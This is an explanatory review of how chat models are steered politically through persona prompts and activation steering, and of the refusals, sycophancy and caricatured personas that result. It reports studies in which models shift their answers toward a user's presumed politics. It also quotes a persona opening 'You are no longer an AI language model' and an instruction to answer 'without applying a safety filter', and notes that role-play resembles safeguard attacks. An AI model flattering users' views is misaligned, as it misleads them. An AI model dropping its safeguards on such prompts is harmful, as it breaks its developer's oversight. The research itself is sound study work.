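# Political steerability of language models: persona prompts, activation steering and refusals

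## What it means to steer a chat model politically

Political steerability is how far a language model's answers move toward a requested political outlook, and whether they do so without refusals or broken text. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that its developer has trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. The two main ways to steer a chat model are persona prompts and activation steering. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a person with stated political views. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal numbers while it runs, without changing the prompt. Neither method works every time. Some models answer as requested, some answer as they did before, and some refuse.

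Many people want a chat model to argue from a particular political position. A speechwriter wants the best case for one side, and a student rehearsing a debate wants an opponent who does not concede. Researchers also use models as stand-ins for people. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) mentions agents that debate politics with humans and simulations of human behaviour and interaction. But *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) warns against treating simulated answers as estimates of what any real population thinks. Its models answered a political questionnaire under many different personas, and most of the answers were still economically left-wing and socially libertarian.

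The worry is that a model can be given a political slant without the user knowing. In one example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) published rules for model behaviour, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and it answers no. OpenAI permits this but concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. The Trump administration has also taken an interest in political slant. Fortune (2025) described its campaign against "woke AI", during which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was advertising its model's neutrality.

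### How a chat model gets its default

Developers make a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, which includes instruction training, developers turn it into an assistant, typically by training it on example dialogues and then on pairs of replies, so that it learns to favour the kind people prefer.

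Models encounter political material in both pretraining and post-training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and used other language models to label each document left, right or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets, with ratios ranging from about 1.7:1 to 6.3:1. Only about 5 percent of pretraining documents and half that share of post-training documents leaned left or right, but the imbalance between the two was greater in post-training.

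Ceron and colleagues then tested the models on 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated with the stances in their training data at 0.88 on average, and the one base model they could follow through post-training already leaned the same way as its later versions. This is good evidence that training data and political leaning are correlated, but weaker evidence that the data cause the leaning, since each correlation rests on eight points and the team did not retrain a model on rebalanced text to see whether its stances changed.

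Developers also train models to handle politics in a particular way. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the model for replies that fit a written list of traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could tell whether the model is conservative or liberal. Another is to avoid producing rhetoric for political advertising or propaganda, and a requested campaign speech might come close to that. Anthropic adds further instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation begins.

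OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec sets balance as the default, but the model should generally present a view from any point on the political spectrum when a user asks for one. Anthropic's document on Claude's values has nearly the same rules, and lets operators, the businesses that build products on the model, change the default. Under both companies' rules, a model should therefore usually comply with a plain request for a conservative or liberal voice.

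### One question, five outcomes

Among the Model Spec's examples is the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" Suppose a user tells a model to answer it as a conservative would. Five kinds of reply can come back, with wording along these lines:

| Outcome | What the reply might look like |
|---|---|
| Compliance | "No. Higher rates punish success and drive investment away." |
| Default answer | "Yes. The wealthy can afford to contribute more." The persona has had no visible effect. |
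| Both-sides answer | More revenue and greater fairness on one side, lost investment and capital flight on the other, and no verdict. |
| Refusal | "I can't take a position on political questions." |
| Broken text | "No no the taxes the conservative the," or a reply that fits none of the permitted answers. |

To tell whether a model is following a persona or giving its default view, researchers need its answer without the persona as a baseline. If a model already favours higher taxes with no persona in the prompt, giving the same answer under a liberal persona is no evidence of steering.

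A model's default answer can also be a both-sides answer. The sample reply to the tax question in OpenAI's Model Spec gives arguments for and against and endorses neither, so a model that follows the Spec gives both sides by default in ordinary conversation. Many experiments instead use a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of a few given answers. A leaning may or may not show in this format. When a user insists that the model pick a side, the Spec's sample reply is to flip an imaginary coin and announce that it came up "yes". A researcher who recorded that "yes" as a political opinion would be mistaken, because the reply is a joke.

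Refusals and broken text look different to a reader but can be recorded under the same label. *When Models Refuse* (Kabir, 2025) labels a reply "null" if the model refuses or if the reply contains no answer. A high null rate shows that steering failed, but someone has to read the replies to learn whether the model refused or produced broken text.

### Leaning, role-play, adaptation and willingness

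A model's "politics" covers at least four separate things, and a model can score high on one and low on another.

A model's default leaning is the political position its answers express when nobody has assigned it a role. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) measured this with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. Across 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of each statement, larger models consistently scored further toward the libertarian left. These scores don't show how easily a model can be steered, because a model with a strong left-wing default may still play a convincing conservative, while a centrist one may refuse to adopt any persona.

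Role-play is the ability to speak from an assigned position, and it is easy to mistake for adaptation to the user. Roughly, "You are a conservative" assigns the model a role, while "I am a conservative" tells it something about the user. If the model's own answers drift rightward after the second statement, researchers call the drift sycophancy. The terms are not settled, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) points out that some work describes adaptation to context as steerability.

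Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, experimentally separated role-play from adaptation. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas, built a short news item around each, and asked 13 models to comment. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, scored every comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Some prompts described the user's political type, while others included an opinion from the user without stating their identity.

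Describing the user was enough to move all 13 models toward that user's presumed side. The gap between a model's rightward and leftward pull reached 15.8 points for Kimi-K2.5 but only 4.6 for Llama-3.3-70B. When the user stated an opinion, however, Llama moved 10.3 points toward it. Kimi moved left even when the user argued from the right.

Fu and colleagues then gave five of the models a persona of their own. The persona accounted for 11 to 25 percent of the variation in where answers sat on the scale, but at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far the user's signals shifted them. A model in a conservative role therefore starts from a different place, but the user's signals shift its answers about as much as before. The exact figures deserve some caution because human ratings of 100 replies correlated with the panel's scores at only 0.63.

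Willingness to answer is another separate property. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) counts unjustified political refusals as one of five kinds of bias, alongside faults such as voicing personal opinions and covering only one side. The Model Spec goes further and calls refusal to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda". Refusals can also distort the other measurements. Fu and colleagues left them out of their average stance scores, as any study that scores each reply must. This hardly mattered in their role-play runs, because one model refused 4 to 5 percent of the time and the rest almost never did. If a model had refused half the conservative requests, its average would have described only the half it answered.

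### What "liberal" and "conservative" stand for

Most of these experiments use American categories. Kim and colleagues took their scale from DW-NOMINATE, a political science method that places members of Congress by how they vote on bills. Its first dimension runs from −1, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative. Fu and colleagues used nine voter types from a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, and they caution that the types may no longer fit the electorate. Kabir used two-choice questions designed to detect liberal views, which a language model had written for an earlier study.

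Political scores depend on the choice of questions more than their labels indicate. In Kabir's set, about 30 percent of the questions concern social welfare and poverty, 5.5 percent tax policy and 0.5 percent gun control, so a "conservative" score on such a set largely reflects answers about the welfare state.

A single left–right axis also discards a lot of information. Kabir found that one dimension captured about 40 percent of the variance in the models' answers. The rest surely includes some noise, but it also includes real political differences. A voter who wants higher taxes and less immigration has no natural place on the line, and neither do the models in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which scores economic and social answers separately. Their economic answers generally moved left on request, while their social answers moved in the authoritarian direction no more often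 than chance. A combined score would have shown a middling result and hidden the difference between the two.

Political terms can change meaning outside the United States. In much of Europe, for example, a liberal economic policy is a free-market one. Ceron and colleagues used European questionnaires and found that models tend to support a "liberal society" and oppose "liberal economic policy", which both count as left-leaning positions.

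### What happens inside the model

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model processes text in a fixed sequence of steps called layers. Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the models Kim and colleagues studied, has 32 of them. Activations are the numbers each layer computes while the model processes a particular text.

For every token the model keeps a running vector, which is simply a long list of numbers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. This running vector is the residual stream. For the last token of an unfinished sentence about taxes, its path looks like this:

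```
"taxes" → r0 ─────(+)→ r1 ─────(+)→ r2 ─ … → r32 → next-token probabilities
          └layer 1─┘   └layer 2─┘
```

Here r0 encodes the token itself, r1 is r0 plus the output of layer 1, and so on. With three numbers in place of the thousands in a real model, r0 might be (0.2, −1.0, 0.5). If layer 1 outputs (0.1, 0.3, 0.0), then r1 is (0.3, −0.7, 0.5). The model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and assigns a higher next-token probability to closer matches.

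Within each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "taxes" comes to reflect its context, including any words about who is supposed to be speaking. The outputs of some heads also reflect political outlook. Kim and colleagues prompted three small models from 2023 to speak as each of 552 US politicians and recorded the output of every head. For the best heads, a weighted sum of these outputs ranked politicians from liberal to conservative with a correlation of about 0.85 to their DW-NOMINATE scores. This was measured on politicians who weren't used to fit the weights.

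A persona prompt enters at the left-hand end of the diagram. It adds tokens to the text, and the attention heads carry their influence into the vectors of the tokens that follow. A steering vector enters partway along, at a layer the experimenter chooses, and is added to the token vectors there just as the layers add their own outputs.

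## Giving a model a political persona by prompt

A persona prompt is ordinary text, so anyone who can type to a chat model can use one. It can include a statement of who the model should be, a list of that person's beliefs, and a rule for the format of the answer. It can go in either the system prompt or the user's message.

The role statement can be very short. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), an experiment in which people discussed politics with GPT-4.1, told the model to hold the viewpoints "typically associated with" a partisan group. Apart from a stance on the topic under discussion, the prompt didn't specify those viewpoints. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) uses a much more detailed prompt. It builds each persona from a form with compulsory fields for policy positions, trusted public figures and emotional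 triggers, then tells the model to stay in character and write British English.

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models demographic personas, such as a Black person or a Muslim, and asked them to classify texts. The models refused more often when they could answer freely than when the prompt forced a choice.

Where instructions are placed also matters, though not predictably. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested the same block of 160 rules for an essay in the system prompt and in the user's message. With the rules in the user's message, Claude Haiku's compliance was 6.6 percentage points higher and Gemini Flash's was 8.7 points lower. The rules weren't political, but the result suggests that a persona tested in one position may not work equally well in the other.

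### Two persona texts compared

Kabir printed the full text of a liberal and a conservative persona. Side by side, they look like this:

| Component | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "You are no longer an AI language model." | The same |
| Role | A person with "strong progressive values" | A person with "strong conservative values" |
| Values | Social justice, economic equality, environmental protection, inclusive policies, collective responsibility | Individual liberty, free-market capitalism, limited government, traditional family structures, national sovereignty, personal responsibility |
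| Role of government | Should correct historical injustices, defend civil rights and promote diversity | No separate line |
| Sceptical of | Unregulated capitalism; the public good comes before corporate interests | Progressive social policies; the Constitution should keep its original meaning |
| Answer | "strictly with A or B", according to "your personal views" | The same |

The liberal belief list has three points and 47 words, while the conservative list has two points and 33 words. The conservative list names one more value, but the liberal list has an extra point about what government should do. Being "skeptical of progressive social policies" also describes little of what a conservative believes, because it mostly identifies the side to oppose.

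Neither persona text mentions abortion, guns or taxes, although Kabir's questions cover all three, so the model has to infer those positions from the rest of the text. The liberal text mentions "environmental protection", which bears on climate more directly than anything in the conservative text. Only the conservative text mentions the family, which gives it the advantage on gender roles. If a model follows one persona better than the other, part of the difference could come from the texts.

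The Democrat and Republican personas in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) are closely matched. Each consists of a party label and three beliefs, and they are 24 and 20 words long, respectively. Neither includes a claim that the model has stopped being an AI.

### Why the opening line might cause a refusal

Kabir's prompt, starting with its opening line, contradicts what developers train chat models to say about themselves. It first cancels the model's identity and then asks for its "personal views". *SpecEval* (2025), which tests how well models follow behaviour specifications, includes a rule against implying that AI systems have a personal identity. In a reply marked as good, the model denies developing preferences the way humans do.

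The wording could also trigger a stock reply. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) discusses "As an AI language model, I do…" as a familiar phrase in assistant transcripts. A prompt containing "AI language model" might make that phrase more likely to follow, even though the prompt tells the model to be something else. Some attacks on safety training rely on role-play, so a line telling the model to drop its identity may also resemble an attack more than "answer as a conservative would" does. Both explanations are plausible guesses.

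There is better evidence that taking on a role in general can cause refusals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues list "I am an AI and don't have personal opinions or beliefs" as a typical reply from a model that fails to adopt a persona. They also asked Gemma-2-9B, one of the two models Kabir studied, to rate how offensive a text was. Adding a demographic persona raised its refusal rate from almost zero to 13 percent.

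Kabir did not test the personas without the opening line, so its effect is unknown. The line alone can't explain why a model would refuse one political side more than the other, because both personas begin with it. It could still widen such a gap if it brings the model close to refusing and the conservative content then triggers a refusal.

An answer of just A or B also doesn't show how far the model has taken on the role. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) grades longer replies from 0 to 3. A reply gets 0 if the model refuses as an AI, 1 if it answers as an AI, 2 if it mixes the AI and the character, and 3 if it stays fully in character. Declining to answer in character also gets 3, which is sensible because a real conservative might decline some questions too.

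### From labels to descriptions

Early experiments mostly steered models with a group label. In 2023, researchers gave models multiple-choice survey questions and told them which group to answer for. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) extended this to free text. They asked 36 models for tweets from a "liberal" or "conservative" viewpoint and compared the emotional tone with that of real tweets. The label had almost no effect on base models. It changed most instruction-tuned models, but on COVID-19 every one of those still sounded more like liberals than conservatives, whichever label the prompt used.

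Newer models can move much further, at least in the positions they take. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Alibaba's Qwen 3 on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. Each model was tested with no persona, with a centrist persona, and with one persona for each corner of the compass (libertarian-left, libertarian-right, authoritarian-left and authoritarian-right). The persona came just before the question and was either a short label or a description of economic and social principles several sentences long. Each type had five wordings. For every model and condition, the team sampled 300 combinations of persona wording, language, answer format and other details, and repeated them at three levels of numerical precision.

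In the main experiment the models wrote no text. The team read the probability that a model assigned to each of the four permitted answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and calculated its position on each axis as

```
C = (1/|S|) × Σ_s Σ_q f_q(p_q,s)
```

Here p_q,s is the set of four probabilities for statement q under setup s, f_q converts them into points on the axis, and S is the set of setups. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 70 percent and "disagree" 30 percent, its score for that statement is 70 percent of the points for agreeing plus 30 percent of the points for disagreeing. Both axes run from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10 (right or authoritarian). The team also reversed the order of the answers and their labels, because a model that always picked the first option would otherwise score +4.36 on the social axis and look authoritarian.

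Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on economics without a persona. A laissez-faire persona moved its score to +6.94 and a Marxist one moved it to −7.42, so ordinary prompts shifted the score across most of the scale.

The next table shows the percentage of each model's most likely answers that pointed in the requested direction, with economic statements before the slash and social statements after it. Guessing would give 50%. The column without a persona shows the percentage of answers that pointed to the libertarian left.

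| Model | No persona | Libertarian-left | Libertarian-right | Authoritarian-left | Authoritarian-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 / 57 | 57 / 63 | 53 / 56 | 58 / 48 | 50 / 53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61 / 65 | 78 / 89 | 81 / 68 | 84 / 47 | 74 / 76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71 / 70 | 84 / 94 | 85 / 70 | 89 / 53 | 77 / 81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55 / 55 | 56 / 63 | 56 / 56 | 61 / 50 | 50 / 56 |
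| Qwen 3 8B | 59 / 60 | 60 / 72 | 65 / 59 | 68 / 46 | 57 / 59 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 65 / 64 | 74 / 82 | 62 / 66 | 77 / 44 | 57 / 66 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67 / 69 | 79 / 89 | 76 / 68 | 83 / 46 | 67 / 75 |

Gemma 3 1B performed at chance throughout, so its position near the centre of the compass doesn't show whether it is politically moderate. Larger models followed the personas much better.

Comparisons between personas also depend on whether one measures a model's final position or how far it moved. The authoritarian-right persona, probably the nearest of the four to an American social conservative, produces a lower percentage of matching answers than the libertarian-left one, but the models started further from that position. Gemma 3 27B gave right-leaning answers to 29 percent of the economic statements without a persona and to 77 percent with the authoritarian-right one, a rise of 48 points. The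 libertarian-left persona raised its left-leaning share by only 13 points.

The authoritarian-left persona was the clearest failure. Excluding the 1B model, an average of 74 percent of its economic answers were left-wing, but only 48 percent of its social answers were authoritarian, compared with about 37 percent without a persona. The prompt therefore had some effect on social answers, but not enough to make them recognisably authoritarian.

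Refusals don't explain this. In a separate run where the models wrote out their reasoning, a search for refusal phrases matched only 0.04 percent of the authoritarian-left replies on social statements. Gemma 3 27B, for example, rejected a claim of racial superiority on the grounds of socialist equality and class solidarity. The questionnaire scores that answer as libertarian, but many authoritarian socialists would have given it too, so the test may be responsible for some of the failure.

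The centrist persona made answers milder without changing their direction much. Gemma 3 27B chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 61 percent of the economic statements by default and on 21 percent with the centrist persona. The share of its answers that leaned left fell only from 71 to 64 percent.

Descriptions generally moved the larger models further towards the economic extremes than labels did, but the length of the persona made no difference for models below 8 billion parameters. This is surprising because a description supplies part of the answer, so it ought to help a model that knows less about politics more than a label, which depends on what the model already associates with the word. The team suggests that small models can't combine a long description with each new statement, but differences in training could also be responsible.

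Details unrelated to the persona also changed the scores. Switching language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. One optional instruction told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the written-answer runs, it shifted social scores in the authoritarian direction for all 12 model variants, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. But it did not reliably improve role-playing. In 48 comparisons, the models followed the persona better with the instruction in 18, worse in 15, and about equally well in the rest.

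Personas can also make models less accurate on tasks that have a correct answer. When the models judged whether 30 debate topics were favourable or unfavourable to their subject, political personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, and the centrist persona by less than 3.

### Arguments without a role

Researchers can also influence a model by putting arguments for one side in the prompt without assigning a role. Kabir calls this argumentative pressure. The method comes from a 2025 study Kabir co-wrote on "belief depth", which is how consistently a model defends a position when someone argues with it.

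The belief-depth study tested 12 models, eight left-leaning and four right-leaning, on 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test. Right-leaning chat models are hard to find, so the researchers created three of the four by training existing models further on right-wing material. Each model responded to the statements in its own words, both with no assigned role and when prompted to answer as a left-leaning or right-leaning person. The researchers then presented the statements again with strong arguments for or against them, written by DeepSeek-R1-32B.

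The scoring rule compares the model's opinion before and after it reads an argument, with agreement scored as +1 and disagreement as −1. If the opinion stays the same, the study counts the belief as "true"; if it changes, the study counts the model as "pretending". One model, for example, changed its opinion on whether protectionism is sometimes necessary but not on whether charity is better than social security.

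With no role assigned, the left-leaning models changed 52 percent of their positions under argument and the right-leaning models changed 42 percent. Firm reversals between roles were much rarer. Each model defended a left-wing position against argument in one role and a right-wing position against argument in another on at most 16 percent of the statements.

"Pretending" is too strong a word for what this test detects. A person who changes their mind after hearing a good argument wasn't necessarily pretending before, and a model that ignores every argument may just be inflexible. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) adds that a model in a debate may have to choose between staying consistent with its earlier answers and arguing persuasively, so departing from those answers need not mean that the belief was shallow.

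Arguments also appear to steer models less than roles do. In Kabir's later experiment, which combined roles with arguments on two models, telling a model to answer as a conservative had more effect than giving it conservative arguments.

### When a persona becomes a caricature

A persona prompt can overshoot, making simulated people's opinions follow party lines more closely than real people's do. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents'. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation among simulated people as among real ones. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were also 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated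 among simulated people as among real ones.

The most advanced model tested, GPT-6.1-Sol, exaggerated the most. Among its personas, differences within each party were only 41 percent as large as among humans. The model answered all of a persona's questions in a single reply, which may have encouraged consistency, so the result doesn't prove that better models produce worse caricatures. But it gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

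Bang and colleagues found that telling a model to avoid stereotypes, and similar remedies, mostly made its answers more random. On one model, simulated people were far less consistent than humans when asked the same question twice. The team got better results by giving each persona a level of political interest, a set of values, and particular issues on which it disagreed with its party, but the pattern of opinions still did not fully match the human one.

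Models also exaggerate partisans' language and their feelings about opponents. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), some partisan hashtags appeared 10 to 15 times as often in the models' posts as in those of the users they were imitating. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) reports that all the simulated Democrats with a full persona described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and that the simulated Republicans described Democrats in similar terms. Removing parts of the persona reduced the hostility, but also made the partisan gap smaller than it is in people.

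Exaggerated personas are a problem for any steerability score based on distance. A model that plays every conservative as an extremist will score higher than one that plays an ordinary conservative, who may well support a few left-wing policies.

### Playing a role and holding a view

A convincing answer in character is poor evidence of what the model would say without the persona. In the belief-depth study, GPT-4o classified replies as sincere or role-played, and it mostly took them at face value. It correctly identified left-leaning models 89 percent of the time when they played the left, but recognised the role-play only 9 percent of the time when they played the right.

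One way to tell whether a model is expressing a view or playing a role is to check whether the view carries over to new situations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and find that, for highly capable models, it generally predicts the answers to new prompts. By that standard, a conservative answer that disappears when the persona prompt is removed reflects the role. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied factual beliefs and likewise distinguished prompting from further training on synthetic documents, which often gave models what the team considered genuine beliefs.

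A persona prompt can still change a model's internal representations as well as its wording. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compared these representations in several Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under a liberal persona, a conservative persona and no system prompt. The direction that separates "liberal" from "conservative" was among those whose relationships to other concepts, such as good and bad or wise and foolish, changed most between the two personas.

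## Steering by adding a vector to the activations

An experimenter can steer a model by measuring the difference between its activations on conservative and liberal texts, storing that difference as a vector (a list of numbers), and adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes. The model returns to its original behavior as soon as the experimenter stops adding the vector.

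### The procedure, with numbers

The basic recipe has six steps:

1. Collect contrasting texts that differ in politics and in as little else as possible, such as statements for and against higher taxes on the wealthy.
2. Run each text through the model and record the residual stream at one layer, often at the last token.
3. Average the activations for each side and subtract one average from the other. The result is the steering vector, v.
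4. Do the same at other layers, test each vector on questions held back for the purpose, and keep the layer with the largest effect. This is a layer sweep.
5. Choose a multiplier, c, by trying several values and reading what comes out.
6. While the model writes its reply, add c times v at the chosen layer for every new token.

As formulas:

```
v  = mean activation (conservative texts) − mean activation (liberal texts)
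h' = h + c·v
```

Here h is the activation the model computed and h' is the one that the next layer receives. Suppose activations had three numbers and the experimenter used two texts per side:

```
conservative   (1.2, 0.6, 1.9)  (0.8,  0.8, 1.1)   mean (1.0, 0.7, 1.5)
liberal        (0.3, 0.3, 2.0)  (0.1, −0.1, 1.0)   mean (0.2, 0.1, 1.5)

v  = (0.8, 0.6, 0.0)
```

The third number varies a lot from text to text, but its average is the same on both sides, so it drops out of v. It might reflect topic or sentence length.

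To see how far an activation lies in the conservative direction, project it onto v: multiply the matching numbers, add the products, and divide by the length of v, which is 1 here. A token with h = (1.0, 0.5, 2.0) has a projection of 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. A negative multiplier pushes it in the liberal direction:

| c | h' | Projection on v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 0.5, 2.0) | 1.1 |
| −1 | (0.2, −0.1, 2.0) | 0.1 |
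| −3 | (−1.4, −1.3, 2.0) | −1.9 |

In this example, conservative texts project to 1.22 on average and liberal texts to 0.22. With c = −1, the token therefore ends up close to where liberal texts normally lie. With c = −3, it ends up far below the lowest of the four texts, which projects to 0.02. The later layers then receive an activation unlike anything ordinary text produces, which is one plausible reason strong steering breaks the output.

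The sign of c depends only on the order of subtraction. Kim and colleagues use positive numbers for conservative steering, and some other teams use them for left-wing steering.

### Choosing a layer and a strength

In most layer sweeps, steering works best near the middle of the model. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models with multipliers of −1 and 1. Steering worked best at or near layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with political vectors in Llama 3 8B. Adding a vector at very early or very late layers either changed almost nothing or disrupted the activations too much.

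The layer where a probe best detects political party isn't necessarily the best layer to steer. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a linear probe at each layer to tell Republican from Democratic tweets. Tam scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a random Republican tweet gets a higher score than a random Democratic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC was near 0.5 in the earliest layers, above 0.92 at layer 14, and highest at the deepest layer. Tam steered at layer 18 instead, because no later layers would act on a change made at the deepest one.

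An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports that choice. One of the ten attention heads that best predicted ideology in Llama-2-7b-chat is in layer 26. Yet steering heads in layers 22 to 32 had no effect on the slant of the model's essays (the correlation between steering strength and slant was −0.022), while steering heads in layers 1 to 21 had a clear effect (0.540).

Multipliers have no common unit. With a raw difference of averages, as in the example above, c = 1 moves an activation by exactly the gap between the two sides. Many teams instead rescale v to length 1, and then the right multiplier depends on how large the model's activations are. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, used a strength of 2,000 on a Gemma model and 200 on a Qwen model, but these numbers don't show that the Gemma model is ten times harder to steer. Tam avoids this problem by setting the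 strength to between 15 and 30 percent of the activation's size.

As a control, *Playing Devil's Advocate* also adds ten random vectors at the same strength, because strong enough steering in any direction might change a model's answers. Political studies would benefit from the same control.

### Five ways to get the vector

| Variant | Material | Steering vector | Where the experimenter adds it |
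|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | One pair of prompts | Difference between their activations | Start of the prompt |
| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | Many pairs of opposite answers | Average difference | Every token after the prompt |
| Probe-chosen heads | Prompts with a known political score | Weights of a linear probe for each head | Outputs of the best-predicting attention heads |
| Logistic regression | Texts labelled left or right | Weights of the classifier | Residual stream, at one or more layers |
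| Steering Target Atoms | Pairs of answers and a sparse autoencoder | Sum of selected features | Residual stream, at one layer |

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced ActAdd. Its best-known vector is the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate". Adding this vector changed a model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent.

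One pair of prompts is quick to write, but the resulting vector also includes every accidental difference between them. CAA reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Panickssery and colleagues give the model a question with two options, followed by the letter of one answer, and record the activation at that letter. They then repeat this with the other letter, so the two prompts differ only in their last letter. A political pair might be "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy? (A) Yes (B) No", ending once in A and once in B. The conservative answer has to be A in about half the questions and B in the rest, or the vector would partly encode the difference between the two letters.

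CAA can also add to the effect of a prompt. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to answers that accept changes to itself. The probability was 0.57 by default, 0.79 with a system prompt encouraging such answers, 0.83 with the vector, and 0.93 with both.

The next two variants start from a linear probe, which learns a weight for each number in the activation so that the weighted sum predicts a label or a score. The weights form a vector as long as the activation, so an experimenter can add them to the activation as a steering vector. Logistic regression is the usual probe for two labels.

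A trained probe can separate the parties much better than a difference of averages. On the tweets, Tam's probe at layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.945, while the difference of averages reached only 0.715. Part of that gap probably comes from the data, since two random tweets from Congress differ in far more than party. Hu and colleagues used contrasting statements on the same topics and found a smaller gap. In Llama 3 8B, the difference of averages classified about 92 percent of statements correctly and the probe about 96 percent. A probe that separates the parties well may still steer poorly, because it may rely on a sign of party that has no influence on what the model writes next.

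Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, used logistic-regression weights as steering vectors to make models less political. They built opposing statements from the Political Compass Test, trained a classifier at each of five layers in two 7-billion-parameter models, and tested the vectors singly and as a weighted average. The averaged vector cut their measure of social bias by about half but barely affected economic bias, which a single-layer vector cut by 28 percent. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) takes a similar approach across more languages.

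Their bias measure is weak because it relies partly on counting words such as "equality" and "diversity" on one side and "traditional" and "heritage" on the other. A reply with none of these words scores zero on that count, so a refusal could score the same as a perfectly balanced answer.

### Steering through a sparse autoencoder

Models represent more concepts than they have numbers in an activation, so concepts overlap and a single number usually contributes to many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites each activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list:

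```
a = f(h·W_enc + b_enc)      features, mostly zero
h ≈ a·W_dec + b_dec         rebuilt activation
```

W_enc, W_dec and the two b terms are learned in training, and f sets weak features to zero. The network is trained to rebuild h accurately with few active features. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a follow-up to the tweet study, uses an SAE that turns 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features and allows only 64 to be active at once.

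Many features correspond to something a person can name. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an earlier example, a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified the feature, the model talked about the bridge.

Finding the right features is harder for something as broad as political outlook. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents Steering Target Atoms, a method that selects them statistically. For each question, it runs a wanted and an unwanted answer through the model and the SAE. It then calculates how much stronger each feature is on average in the wanted answers, and how much more often it is active there. It keeps the features that pass a threshold on both measures, sets the others to zero, and uses W_dec to convert the result back into an ordinary steering vector. If the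 method were used to steer a model toward conservative answers, it would probably keep a feature that is active in 90 percent of conservative answers and 10 percent of liberal ones, and it would drop a feature for numbered lists that is equally common in both.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on safety. It raised Gemma-2-9B-it's average score on two safety benchmarks from 84 to 98 percent, compared with 95 percent for CAA and 89 percent for a handwritten prompt. But it also lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 76 to 72 percent, while CAA lowered it only to 75.

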